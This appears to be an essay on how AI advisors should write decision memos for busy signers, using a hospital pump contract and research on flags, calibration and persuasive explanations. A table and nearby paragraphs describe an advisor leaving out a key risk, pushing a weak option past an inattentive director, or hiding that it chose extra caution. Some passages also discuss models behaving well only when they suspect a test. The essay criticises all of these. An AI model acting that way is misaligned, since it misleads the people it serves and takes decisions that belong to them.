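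Reading also loses money when the reader stops good advice. Suppose a reader stops half of all bad advice and 5% of good advice. At 95% accuracy, reading a memo is worth $2,025 before counting the reader's time. At 98% it is worth $510, and at 99% only $5, because the loss from stopping good advice almost cancels out the gain from stopping bad advice. These figures illustrate Aghion and Tirole's point about the well-informed subordinate. As advisors improve, careful reading will become harder to justify financially and harder to rely on as a backup.

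With these values, making the advisor more accurate is worthwhile even if the signer reads less as a result. If a rise in accuracy from 95% to 98% led every signer to stop reading, the value of a memo would still increase from $5,180 to $7,800. The conclusion could change if the few remaining errors were the most expensive ones, because the model uses one average loss and doesn't account for rare disasters. It also leaves out the value of having a director who can explain the decision.

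### Adding care and exploiting inattention

Not every change an advisor might make for an inattentive signer is suspect. One way to sort these changes is to ask what effect each would have if the director reads the recommendation and if the director doesn't.

| What the advisor does | If the director doesn't read | If the director reads |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the price and the maker's plans | Fewer bad contracts go through | Fewer bad contracts reach the director, at some extra cost |
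| Moves the withdrawal risk to the first line | Nothing changes | The director sees the risk sooner |
| Leaves out the withdrawal risk | The file misleads anyone who opens it later | The director decides without a key fact |
| Recommends a weak option because nobody is likely to object | The weak option takes effect | The director may stop it |
| Recommends one year and hides that caution is the reason | The hospital pays for caution it didn't choose | The director can't judge whether the caution is worth the price |

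The changes in the first two rows add care. They do no harm if the advisor has misjudged the reader, and they would still work if the advisor announced them. Leaving out the risk or pushing through a weak option exploits the director's inattention. The last row is harder to judge, because the advisor may well be acting for the hospital's good but is still using the director's inattention to make a choice that belongs to someone else. Stating the reason for the caution would mostly fix this.

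The arguments for writing the same memo every time clearly rule out exploiting the director's inattention, but they also apply to changes that don't exploit it. The argument from delegation counts against repeated demands for the director's attention, however well meant. The advisor may also guess wrong about whether the director will read the memo, which is a reason not to make a recommendation more cautious than a careful director would need. The argument about trust applies even to harmless differences if they depend on a private guess, because an outsider can't easily check how the advisor makes that guess.

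None of these arguments counts against taking extra care with every memo. In the model, checks that raise accuracy from 95% to 98% are worth $3,300 per memo when nobody reads it, $2,892 when the signer catches 13.6% of errors, and only $300 when the signer catches every error. If the checks cost $1,000, they would pay for themselves at any catch rate below about 77%. Anthropic's testers were far below that figure, so the advisor could run the checks on every memo without guessing whether a particular director would read it.

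The hospital can therefore get consistent behaviour and the care of someone making the decision by having the advisor write every memo as if nobody will read it. Where it is impractical to run every check on every purchase, the size and reversibility of the commitment are better guides than the director's habits, because an auditor can verify both from the contract. The hospital could also tell the advisor that nobody reviews purchases below a certain amount. The advisor would then be following a known instruction instead of looking for signs that the director had stopped paying attention.

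A fixed policy has a drawback, because an advisor that ignored all evidence about its reader would send the same two pages to a director who had studied the contract and to one who had never heard of the pump. Adjusting the length and background for the reader seems harmless as long as the recommendation, the main risk and the standard of checking stay the same.

### What the published guidance asks for

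Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave and offers some guidance on an inattentive signer. The constitution says Claude should convey its beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has, and never create a false impression, including by "selective emphasis". That rules out burying the withdrawal risk on page two in the hope that nobody reads that far. It also says Claude should be open about any help it holds back, so an advisor shouldn't deliberately do a weaker job while implying that it has done its best.

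They accept reliance on AI that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone asks for computer code without wanting to learn how to write it. A director might well endorse leaving the price check to the advisor, but would be less likely to endorse having signed a $1.2 million commitment without knowing its main risk.

The constitution also supports, though less directly, the view that the advisor should take as much care as someone making the decision. It says Claude should weigh several factors, including how severe and reversible a harm is and whether Claude is its proximate cause. Askell and Carlsmith generally treat direct harms as worse than harms that occur through another person's free action. Normally, the director's decision to sign is a free action that comes between the advice and its result. If the director signs everything unread, signing provides very little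 check on the advice, and the advisor's responsibility looks closer to that of someone who made the decision. This argument extends Askell and Carlsmith's reasoning, but it fits Aghion and Tirole's account of real authority.

Askell and Carlsmith also warn against needless caveats, wishy-washy answers and checking in more than a simple task requires. They don't regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. An advisor that attached ten warnings to every memo to protect itself would be ignoring this part of the text. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the post that introduced the document, concedes that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it.

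On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes doing work that people can rely on. If a director is likely to sign a contract without reading the advisor's recommendation, human agency is a reason to write the recommendation so that the director will read it, while care is a reason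 for the advisor to check its own work more thoroughly.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new text in which OpenAI criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should bring up overlooked consequences and help the person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what someone may eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". By the same reasoning, an advisor that is 99% sure the director will sign should not act as if it already has the signature, nor should it quietly substitute a safer contract because it is sure the director would prefer it after some thought.

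Another new rule, which OpenAI ranks among its highest-level instructions, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, when the direct effects matter as much. The rule is about tests, but a similar worry applies to inattentive readers, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test gives people false confidence. An advisor has more reason for care when nobody is reading than in a test, because an unread memo goes straight into effect, while a memo written in a test may affect nothing.

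Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new version's examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A director who signs without reading closely is a difficult case, because respecting their choices and protecting their interests can require different memos. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text and says it is exploring new training methods.

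The most specific guidance on advice comes from Forethought, a research group that doesn't sell a model. Its short research note *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (April 2026) proposes wording for documents like the constitution and the Model Spec. The author spent a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions very tentative. The draft describes the model as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker", which may ask whether the person should be making an unusually consequential decision quickly, alone or with the information at hand. The author also wrote four scenarios and compared the replies of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice he or she had hoped for. The models often went straight into a detailed analysis without questioning how the person was making the decision.

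One scenario resembles the purchasing director's position. An executive is about to meet four teams that want computing power and asks the advisor how to divide it. In the model answer, the advisor first asks whether such an important decision should depend on who argues best in a meeting. The executive replies that there is no time for a longer process. The advisor accepts this and recommends more for the team working on AI safety, disclosing that its view rests partly on benefits to society and not only on the company's near-term priorities. It also suggests telling the meeting that the process for such decisions needs another look. When the executive rejects the recommendation and asks for help justifying a small allocation, the advisor states its disagreement and then helps. It questions the process more than once but never delays the decision, which stays with the executive, who has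 formal authority.

Forethought recognises that such questions can annoy people, especially if they come too often. In its draft, it tells the advisor not to reframe a decision (question how the person has posed it) if the person would find that frustrating, and offers a rule of thumb: "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?" The test is useful because it counts annoyance as a drawback, which someone worried only about missed errors might forget.

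The standard of avoiding frustration, now or in hindsight, is harder to apply to a person who signs without reading. A busy director will find almost any interruption frustrating, so an advisor that avoided predictable frustration would say least to the signers who most need a warning. The draft partly offsets this by giving the advisor more reason to speak up as the stakes rise. The director's reaction can also change in hindsight. The director would resent a question about the pump contract today but be grateful for it if the maker withdrew the pump next year, and the advisor has to decide whether to ask before anyone knows if that will happen.

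The test works better for a policy than for a single memo. If the advisor questioned all forty of the day's recommendations, most of the interruptions would concern sound advice, and the director would soon learn to dismiss them all. If it questioned only the two largest commitments the hospital couldn't undo, the director might be annoyed most days but, at the end of the year, still want the advisor to continue.

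## Putting the uncertainty first

Opening the memo with the advisor's main doubt is the easiest way to make a busy director pause before signing. This helps only if the advisor picks the right doubt and doesn't open every memo this way.

### What a single figure hides

The advisor's 85% confidence in the three-year pump contract could cover several kinds of doubt.

| What is uncertain | In the pump memo | What would settle it |
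|---|---|---|
| A fact | The price may be out of date | The current price list |
| A forecast | The maker may withdraw the pump | Nothing completely, though the maker's answer would help |
| The signer's goals | The hospital may prefer a steady budget to the lowest average cost | The director or the finance committee |
| Options not examined | The maker might offer a two-year contract or an exit clause | More work by the advisor |

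The confidence figure is the same whether the doubt is about the price, which the director can check in two minutes, or about the maker's plans, which requires the director to decide how much risk the hospital should take. The figure may also leave out doubts about goals and unexamined options, since an advisor could be 99% sure that three years is better than one without having considered two.

An advisor can also be wrong without having any doubt to report. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on picking puzzle pieces from a person's description. The models reported more doubt when the description was vaguer. Adding look-alike pieces instead raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely changed the reported doubt. The models tended to settle on one look-alike, about as confidently as on the right piece. An advisor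 that had looked up a similarly named pump might make the same kind of mistake.

Current models' stated confidence also exceeds their accuracy on average, according to the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026). The three-year contract stops being the better choice at about a 20% chance of withdrawal, so an advisor that estimates 15% would be wrong to recommend it if that estimate were about five points too low.

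### What a flag is worth

A *flag* is a mark or sentence the advisor adds to a memo that needs more of the signer's attention than usual. Suppose an advisor writes 1,000 memos, of which 50 are wrong, and flags 40 of the wrong ones and 60 of the right ones. A flagged memo is wrong 40% of the time, and an unflagged one about 1% of the time (10 in 900). If the advisor flags all 1,000, a flagged memo is wrong 5% of the time, which is the overall error rate, so the signer learns nothing new from the flag.

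The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a flag tells the signer. It is the chance that a wrong memo gets a flag, divided by the chance that a right memo gets one:

(40/50) ÷ (60/950) ≈ 12.7

Multiplying the odds that a memo is wrong by this ratio raises them from 1 to 19 (5%) to about 2 to 3 (40%). A caveat that appears on every memo has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds. The notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which Michael and colleagues quote, is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answer to check.

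With flags this good, the director would see about four flagged memos a day. Spending one minute on each of the other thirty-six would leave 21 minutes for each flagged one. The flag could also change whether the director signs. If good advice gains $10,000 and bad advice loses $100,000, signing pays only when the chance of error is below about 9%. The director should sign an unflagged memo and leave a flagged one unsigned until someone has checked it.

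A model's own sense of doubt may produce much weaker flags. In the puzzle task, hedging whenever a model's doubt was above its median would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong moves but also 41% to 48% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 1.7. Among the 1,000 memos, a flag this weak would raise a flagged memo's chance of error from 5% to between 6% and 8%. That is still below 9%, so the director should sign the flagged memos anyway.

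Systems built to predict one kind of problem can do better. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* describes a simulated warning system for patients about to have cancer treatment. Nausea got worse in 9.2% of all cases and in 28.5% of those with a nausea alarm. However, the alarms caught only about a third of the cases in which nausea got worse.

The same simulation shows how flags add up. The system covered nine symptoms, and an alarm rate of 10% for each meant that 35.7% of treatments had at least one alarm. A single risk cutoff that kept the total at 10% produced no nausea alarms. An advisor with separate flags for prices, forecasts and legal terms would have the same problem, and someone at the hospital would have to decide which kinds of error to leave unflagged.

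### What happens to attention as flags multiply

People who set up alarms usually worry most about missing something, so they set thresholds very low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and reports that most of the resulting alarms turn out to be false, and operators respond more slowly or not at all. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians can override more than 90% of medication alerts, and overriding can become a habit. But an override doesn't prove alert fatigue, because the clinician may have had a good reason for it, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out.

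Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They studied 112 primary care clinicians who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline in the months after they were introduced.

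Taken literally, the 30% figure means that clinicians accept the most reminders per visit when they are shown about three, and that a fourth lowers the total. This conclusion is tentative because the data are observational, and the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that raising five doubts in one memo, or the same doubt every week, could do more harm than a long queue of memos.

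Experiments on false alarms have had mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds once the researchers added false alarms, whether or not the system was fairly reliable. But in some earlier driving simulations, people complied about equally at different false alarm rates. Removing poor alarms seems to help. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, which compared two groups of 15, participants responded to a larger share of their alarms when the settings fitted the patient's condition and produced fewer alarms.

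### Words and numbers

The best-known warning about vague doubt comes from Sherman Kent, a historian who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates. In 1951 Kent's group wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* proposed fixed ranges for such phrases, but some colleagues resisted the idea as false precision.

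In early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The general who led their review later said the phrase had meant about 30%. The invasion failed within three days. Kennedy might have gone ahead anyway, but he would have found it harder to take 30% as encouragement.

American intelligence agencies now follow a directive, ICD 203, that ties each term for likelihood to a range of probabilities. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Analysts must also keep the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgment in separate sentences, because a reader can easily confuse the two.

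Fixed terms would only partly solve the pump memo's problem. A 15% chance of withdrawal counts as "very unlikely", which sounds safe to ignore. The same term covers a 5% chance, at which the three-year contract would save $134,000 on average, and a 20% chance, at which it would lose a little money, so the signer couldn't tell from the term alone whether to sign.

AI advisors add another source of confusion, because models often attach much less doubt to a word like "possible" than people do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this by collecting human ratings of 115 phrases and comparing them with how models used the same phrases. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) also reports that models assign higher probabilities to such phrases than people do, and that models differ most from one another on "possible". Human readers also take the same word to mean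 a higher chance when the event is common or its consequences are severe, according to research that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people would rely on an AI's answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it opened with "I am certain it's". The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure" but 84% for "I'm pretty confident", although few writers would choose carefully between those two. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase.

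A number avoids most of these problems but can look more exact than it is. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against presenting a model's confident language as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for that task. To do that, the hospital would have to compare the advisor's past percentages on maintenance contracts with what happened.

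### Experiments on displayed doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested 404 people in the US on eight yes-or-no medical questions, which they could research as they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For two groups, half of the AI's answers expressed doubt, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

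| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only first-person doubt made a statistically significant difference compared with the AI that expressed none. It also made people less willing to use the system.

The researchers placed the doubts at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one. Accuracy probably rose because the AI was so often wrong that any extra caution helped. Within the first-person group, a doubt lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right (92.2% to 89.2%) and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (43.6% to 52.0%). If those rough, exploratory estimates held elsewhere, random doubts would reduce overall accuracy for any advisor that was right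 more than about 74% of the time. Such doubts could still be worthwhile if a wrong approval did far more harm than a wrong refusal.

In 2026 Poelitz and colleagues tested the effect of better-targeted doubts. They showed 210 people in the UK recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces on a board that most of them couldn't see, and asked whether they would accept each move. The AI was right only 36% of the time.

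| What the AI's message contained | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 78% | 79% |
| A precise description of the piece as well | 57% | 79% |
| The description, plus doubt on about half of the wrong moves and no right ones | 36% | 74% |
| The description, plus doubt whenever the model was unsure | 50% | 60% |

The researchers used the answer key to choose where to place the doubts in the third row, which no real advisor could do. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, people accepted fewer right moves, and the differences from showing the description alone could have been due to chance. The description alone accounted for about half of the drop from 78% to 36% in accepted wrong moves, and writing it didn't require knowing which moves were wrong. It gave people something to compare with their own instruction. A pump memo could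 do the same by stating the exact pump model, the contract dates and the date of the price list.

How uncertainty is displayed may also matter. Subramanian (2021), in *Communicating uncertain information from deep learning models to users*, found no significant benefit from plain confidence bars in an image-recognition task with 286 people. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, then added percentages and coloured the bars from green to red. Among 201 people identifying plants and animals, accuracy rose from 52% to 57%, although always choosing the AI's first suggestion would have scored 59%. The gain was significant for plants, which participants said they knew little about, but not for animals. People who rated their knowledge higher became less confident when they saw the percentages.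 A purchasing director who knows contracts well might therefore make similar choices with less confidence.

Explaining the AI's uncertainty at length may add little. Sun found that people were equally confident in their decisions (5.78 on a seven-point scale) whether or not they saw such an explanation.

People can learn to correct for a consistently overconfident advisor if they find out when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise reports that people matched their reliance to an AI's reliability when they learned the right answers. But Li and Steyvers gave feedback within seconds, fifty times in a row.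 A director may wait a year to learn whether the maker withdrew the pump, and will rarely learn whether a rejected contract would have been better.

### Showing fewer levels of confidence

Showing people less of what the AI has worked out can sometimes improve their decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 American loan specialists, who had 12 years of experience on average. Each decided on 50 real past loan applications, ten under each of five conditions. They saw either no AI advice, the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, or only whether that estimate was above 30%, 50% or 70%.

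| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 68% |
| The full estimate | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

Suppose the AI puts the chance of repayment at 55%. A specialist with a slight bad feeling about the applicant might refuse the loan, even though the AI's estimate already reflects everything in the application. If the AI reports only "above 50%", the specialist can't tell this applicant from one at 90%, and so is more likely to approve. *Calibrated coarsening* means setting the threshold close to the point where someone relying on the AI alone would switch from refusing to approving. Here that point was 50%, because specialists earned the same bonus for approving a good loan as for refusing a bad one. They also decided about 7% faster with this message than with the full estimate.

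The method worked by getting people to follow the AI more often. That was appropriate in this experiment because the specialists knew nothing that the AI didn't, and the AI alone would have been right 82% of the time. But the purchasing director may know what the sales representative said about the pump, and a method that discourages overruling the advisor could keep that information out of the decision.

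For the pump contract, the threshold would be a 20% chance of withdrawal. But if the memo reported only that the chance was "below 20%", the reader couldn't tell whether it was 15% or 1%. Three levels would probably work better, with the middle one for cases where a single new fact could change the answer.

### Blame and false reassurance

Stating a doubt in the first line also protects the advisor's maker. If the pump disappears after a year, the file will show that the director knew about the risk and signed anyway. A few participants in the medical experiment suspected this kind of motive, and one told Kim and colleagues that the system expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

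The hospital could make defensive flagging harder by requiring every flag to name something the director can do and the advisor can't. "Prices may have changed" would fail, because the advisor can look up the price. The hospital could also track how often flagged and unflagged memos turn out to be wrong. An advisor that flagged nearly everything would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, which anyone could see by checking the record.

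A stated doubt can also reassure people too much. The director may assume that an advisor so frank about the maker's plans has checked everything else, or that a memo with no stated doubt is safe to sign. The evidence for this is mixed. When Poelitz and colleagues placed doubts according to the model's own uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that carried no doubt, compared with 56% when no moves carried any, a small difference. In the medical experiment, people who had seen some first-person doubts seemed warier even of the AI's confident answers. When those answers were wrong, these people still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for the group that never saw a doubt.

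Over months, a director would probably learn to skim unflagged memos, which could still be worthwhile. Without any flags, a director who matched the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would stop about 7 of the 50 wrong memos. A director who read only the 100 flagged memos would do better if they caught more than 17% of the 40 errors among them. But the other ten errors would go through unread, and the result could be worse overall if those included the most expensive mistakes.

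### The opening of the pump memo

The memo could begin like this:

> I could not confirm that the maker will keep supporting this pump. I put the chance of withdrawal after year one at 15%, which would waste $740,000. I still recommend renewing for three years at $1.2 million, which saves $180,000 if support continues. Above a 20% chance of withdrawal, renewing yearly is cheaper. Have you heard that the maker is winding this pump down? If so, I recommend renewing for one year at $460,000.

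This takes about twenty seconds to read. The advisor leaves out the price check, which it could do itself, and asks only for what the director alone might know. The doubt belongs in the first line because a small change in the forecast would change the recommendation. If the chance of withdrawal were 1%, the memo should open with the recommendation instead.

None of these experiments compared putting a doubt in the first line with putting the same doubt on the second page. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether specialists saw the AI's advice before or after the loan application, and the order made no systematic difference. But their specialists had both in front of them when they decided, whereas a director who stops after the first line will see only that line.

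## Giving the strongest case against the recommendation

After its opening lines, the pump memo would normally give reasons for the three-year contract. In several experiments, an AI's reasons made people more willing to accept its advice whether the advice was right or wrong, even though bad reasons should help people spot bad advice. Adding the best case for the other option might correct this, if the director reads it and takes it seriously.

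### What one-sided reasons do

The test closest to the director's situation took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators decide which of 48 health proposals should advance to the next round, and reported the results in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a working paper from Harvard Business School and its partners. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each proposal. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a bare recommendation, or a recommendation with written reasons.

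| What the AI recommended | Agreed without seeing it | Agreed with a bare recommendation | Agreed when it came with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The bare recommendation raised agreement by 19 points. Adding reasons raised it by only 2 more points overall and about 5 when the AI rejected a proposal, but by 12 when the AI rejected one on a matter of judgment. On factual criteria, agreement dropped slightly with reasons, but that could easily be chance. Evaluators can look up whether a proposal meets a factual criterion, so reasons seem to have had the most influence where evaluators had nothing to check them against. The pattern was much the same for experts and non-experts.

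More agreement would be welcome if it led to better choices. In the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both groups with AI help chose better proposals than evaluators without it, but adding reasons to the recommendation brought no further improvement. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), a newer version reports that bare recommendations improved evaluators' decisions but recommendations with reasons did not.

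In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says that when the AI wrongly rejected good proposals, evaluators overruled it 80% of the time if they saw only its recommendation, but only 40% of the time if they also saw its reasons. The AI rejected just 28 proposals in all, so this comparison is probably based on only a few.

Showing reasons also had a benefit. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the study, reports that evaluators who saw reasons let fewer weak proposals through. The AI's reasons mostly strengthened its rejections, which made the evaluators more cautious. The pump memo's reasons would support spending $1.2 million, so the same kind of influence would make the director less cautious.

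A more controlled experiment found a similar pattern. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word to discourage skimming. The explanations didn't noticeably change how often people were right, but they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive styles may also have made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

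Some claims about the harm done by AI explanations go further than the data. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) draws on a paper by Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus, first titled "The Persuasion Paradox". In that paper, people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw its explanation and 37.5% when they saw its confidence instead. In August 2026 the researchers revised the paper, reported that the differences between the types of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and dropped the word "persuasion".

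Leaving out all reasons would work poorly for the hospital, because the director has to explain the contract to the finance committee. According to Okoone, Lane's team suggests testing a different remedy, which is to give reasons both for accepting and for rejecting.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Long before AI, organisations used a version of this remedy by appointing a *devil's advocate*, someone whose job is to argue against a plan regardless of their own view of it.

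Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, pooled laboratory experiments on this practice. Participants received an expert plan alone, the plan with a critique of its assumptions, or two plans built on opposite assumptions. Those who saw the critique generally made better decisions than those who saw only the plan. The benefit of two opposing plans was less clear. For the pump contract, these results favour one recommendation with a good objection attached over two complete memos.

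Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an appointed critic could replace someone who really disagrees. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups containing a real dissenter with groups containing a devil's advocate. The real dissenter led people to produce more original ideas. Nemeth's team also found signs that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. These results suggest that people discount an objection when they know the speaker doesn't hold it. They don't contradict Schwenk's results, because producing original ideas is different from making correct decisions.

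An advisor that argues against its own recommendation looks more like the appointed critic. The director knows the memo will recommend three years however good the objection is, and may treat the objection as a formality. The advisor also works from one file, so if the price in that file is out of date, the cases for and against the contract will both use the wrong price. The advisor may do better than a human critic in one respect, because it doesn't have to keep working with a colleague whose plan it has just attacked.

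The hospital could look for real disagreement by giving a second copy of the model the same file, without the recommendation, and asking it to choose. If the copy chose one year, it would be disagreeing without having been asked to. But copies of one model mostly agree, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with analysts when the agent had no instructions to take sides. Agreement between copies would therefore be weak evidence that the recommendation was right, but a split would deserve the director's attention.

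Better still, the advisor could show the draft to someone with reasons to oppose the contract, such as the head of equipment, and report their answer, as is done in completed staff work.

### Evidence instead of advocacy

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) proposes *evaluative AI*, which doesn't necessarily recommend anything. The system helps rule out unlikely options or suggests new ones. The person decides which hypotheses to explore and when to stop. For each hypothesis the person picks, the system supplies the evidence for and against it, or the evidence that favours it over a rival.

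With the pump contract, the director might ask whether the maker will withdraw the pump after a year. The system could list the maker's launch of a newer model as evidence that it will, and its recent order for spare parts as evidence that it won't. The director would then weigh the evidence instead of judging an argument that the advisor had built towards a conclusion.

Some versions of evaluative AI put a number on each piece of evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for images of possible skin cancers, and Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that a design of this kind made people more accurate but slightly more likely to reject good advice. Both use the *weight of evidence*, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

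weight = log [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)]

H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. The weight is positive for evidence that supports the hypothesis, negative for evidence against it and zero for irrelevant evidence. The weights of independent pieces of evidence add up, so a reader can see which ones matter most.

The advisor can use this to choose its objection. Yearly renewal becomes cheaper when the chance of withdrawal reaches 20%. News that is 1.4 times as likely if the maker is planning a withdrawal as if it isn't would raise that chance from 15% to 20%. If the sales representative's remark is four times as likely in that case, it raises the chance from 15% to 41%. An objection that the contract is administratively inconvenient doesn't change the chance of withdrawal, so it belongs in the memo only if the inconvenience costs more than the contract saves.

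Miller's design depends on the person asking questions, and a director with three minutes may ask none. The advisor could keep its recommendation but use Miller's method to set out the evidence on the one hypothesis that would change the decision. The advisor would still select the evidence, though, and Miller wanted the person to have that control.

### Language models as opponents

Researchers have begun to test language models that argue against a view or for both sides, although few of the tests resemble a memo. Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story. The models could quote the story, but the human judges couldn't read it. Judges who read the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. Some of that gain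 must have come from the quotations rather than from hearing two sides. A director with forty memos also couldn't read a whole debate on each one, as the judges did for each question.

A language model playing devil's advocate in a group may help people who already have doubts. After one such test, described in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But the effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another junior member thought it better to save their energy if the outcome would be the same. The researchers warn that too much opposition could overload people and put them off using the tool.

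That first reaction may matter most for the director. Anthropic's analysts often gave up a stated preference when the agent disagreed, and many later repeated its arguments as their own. A director who has heard that the pump is close to failing could likewise drop that doubt after reading a confident case for three years. If the memo also gave the case for one year, the director would have a reason to keep the doubt and mention it.

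More analysis doesn't help by itself. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used advice from an AI to predict incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding a language model's analysis didn't significantly change their accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, whether they saw it all at once or piece by piece. The researchers point out that the pieces came in random order, which gave people no help in finding the most important one. An advisor that listed six arguments against the pump contract would likewise leave the director to work out which one matters most.

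A two-sided memo can also mislead if the advisor writes one side better than the other. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a similar risk by having two advocates argue hard legal questions before a language model and looking at how its decisions vary with the quality of each advocate. The goal is a judge that responds to compelling arguments but isn't overly impressionable. The director has less protection than a court because the same advisor writes both sides of the memo, whereas the parties in court choose their own advocates.

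### A weak and a strong version

A useful opposing case needs three things: a consideration that would change the decision, a fact that would settle the matter, and the name or role of someone who holds the opposing view. A weak one for the pump contract might read:

> A shorter contract would offer more flexibility, and some stakeholders may prefer it. However, the benefits of the three-year contract outweigh these concerns.

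This would fit any contract the hospital has ever signed. It gives the director nothing to look up and nobody to call. A strong version is hardly longer:

> Renewing yearly would save $740,000 if the maker withdraws the pump after year one. The head of equipment prefers yearly renewal because the maker dropped its last model early. A binding promise of three years' support would settle the question.

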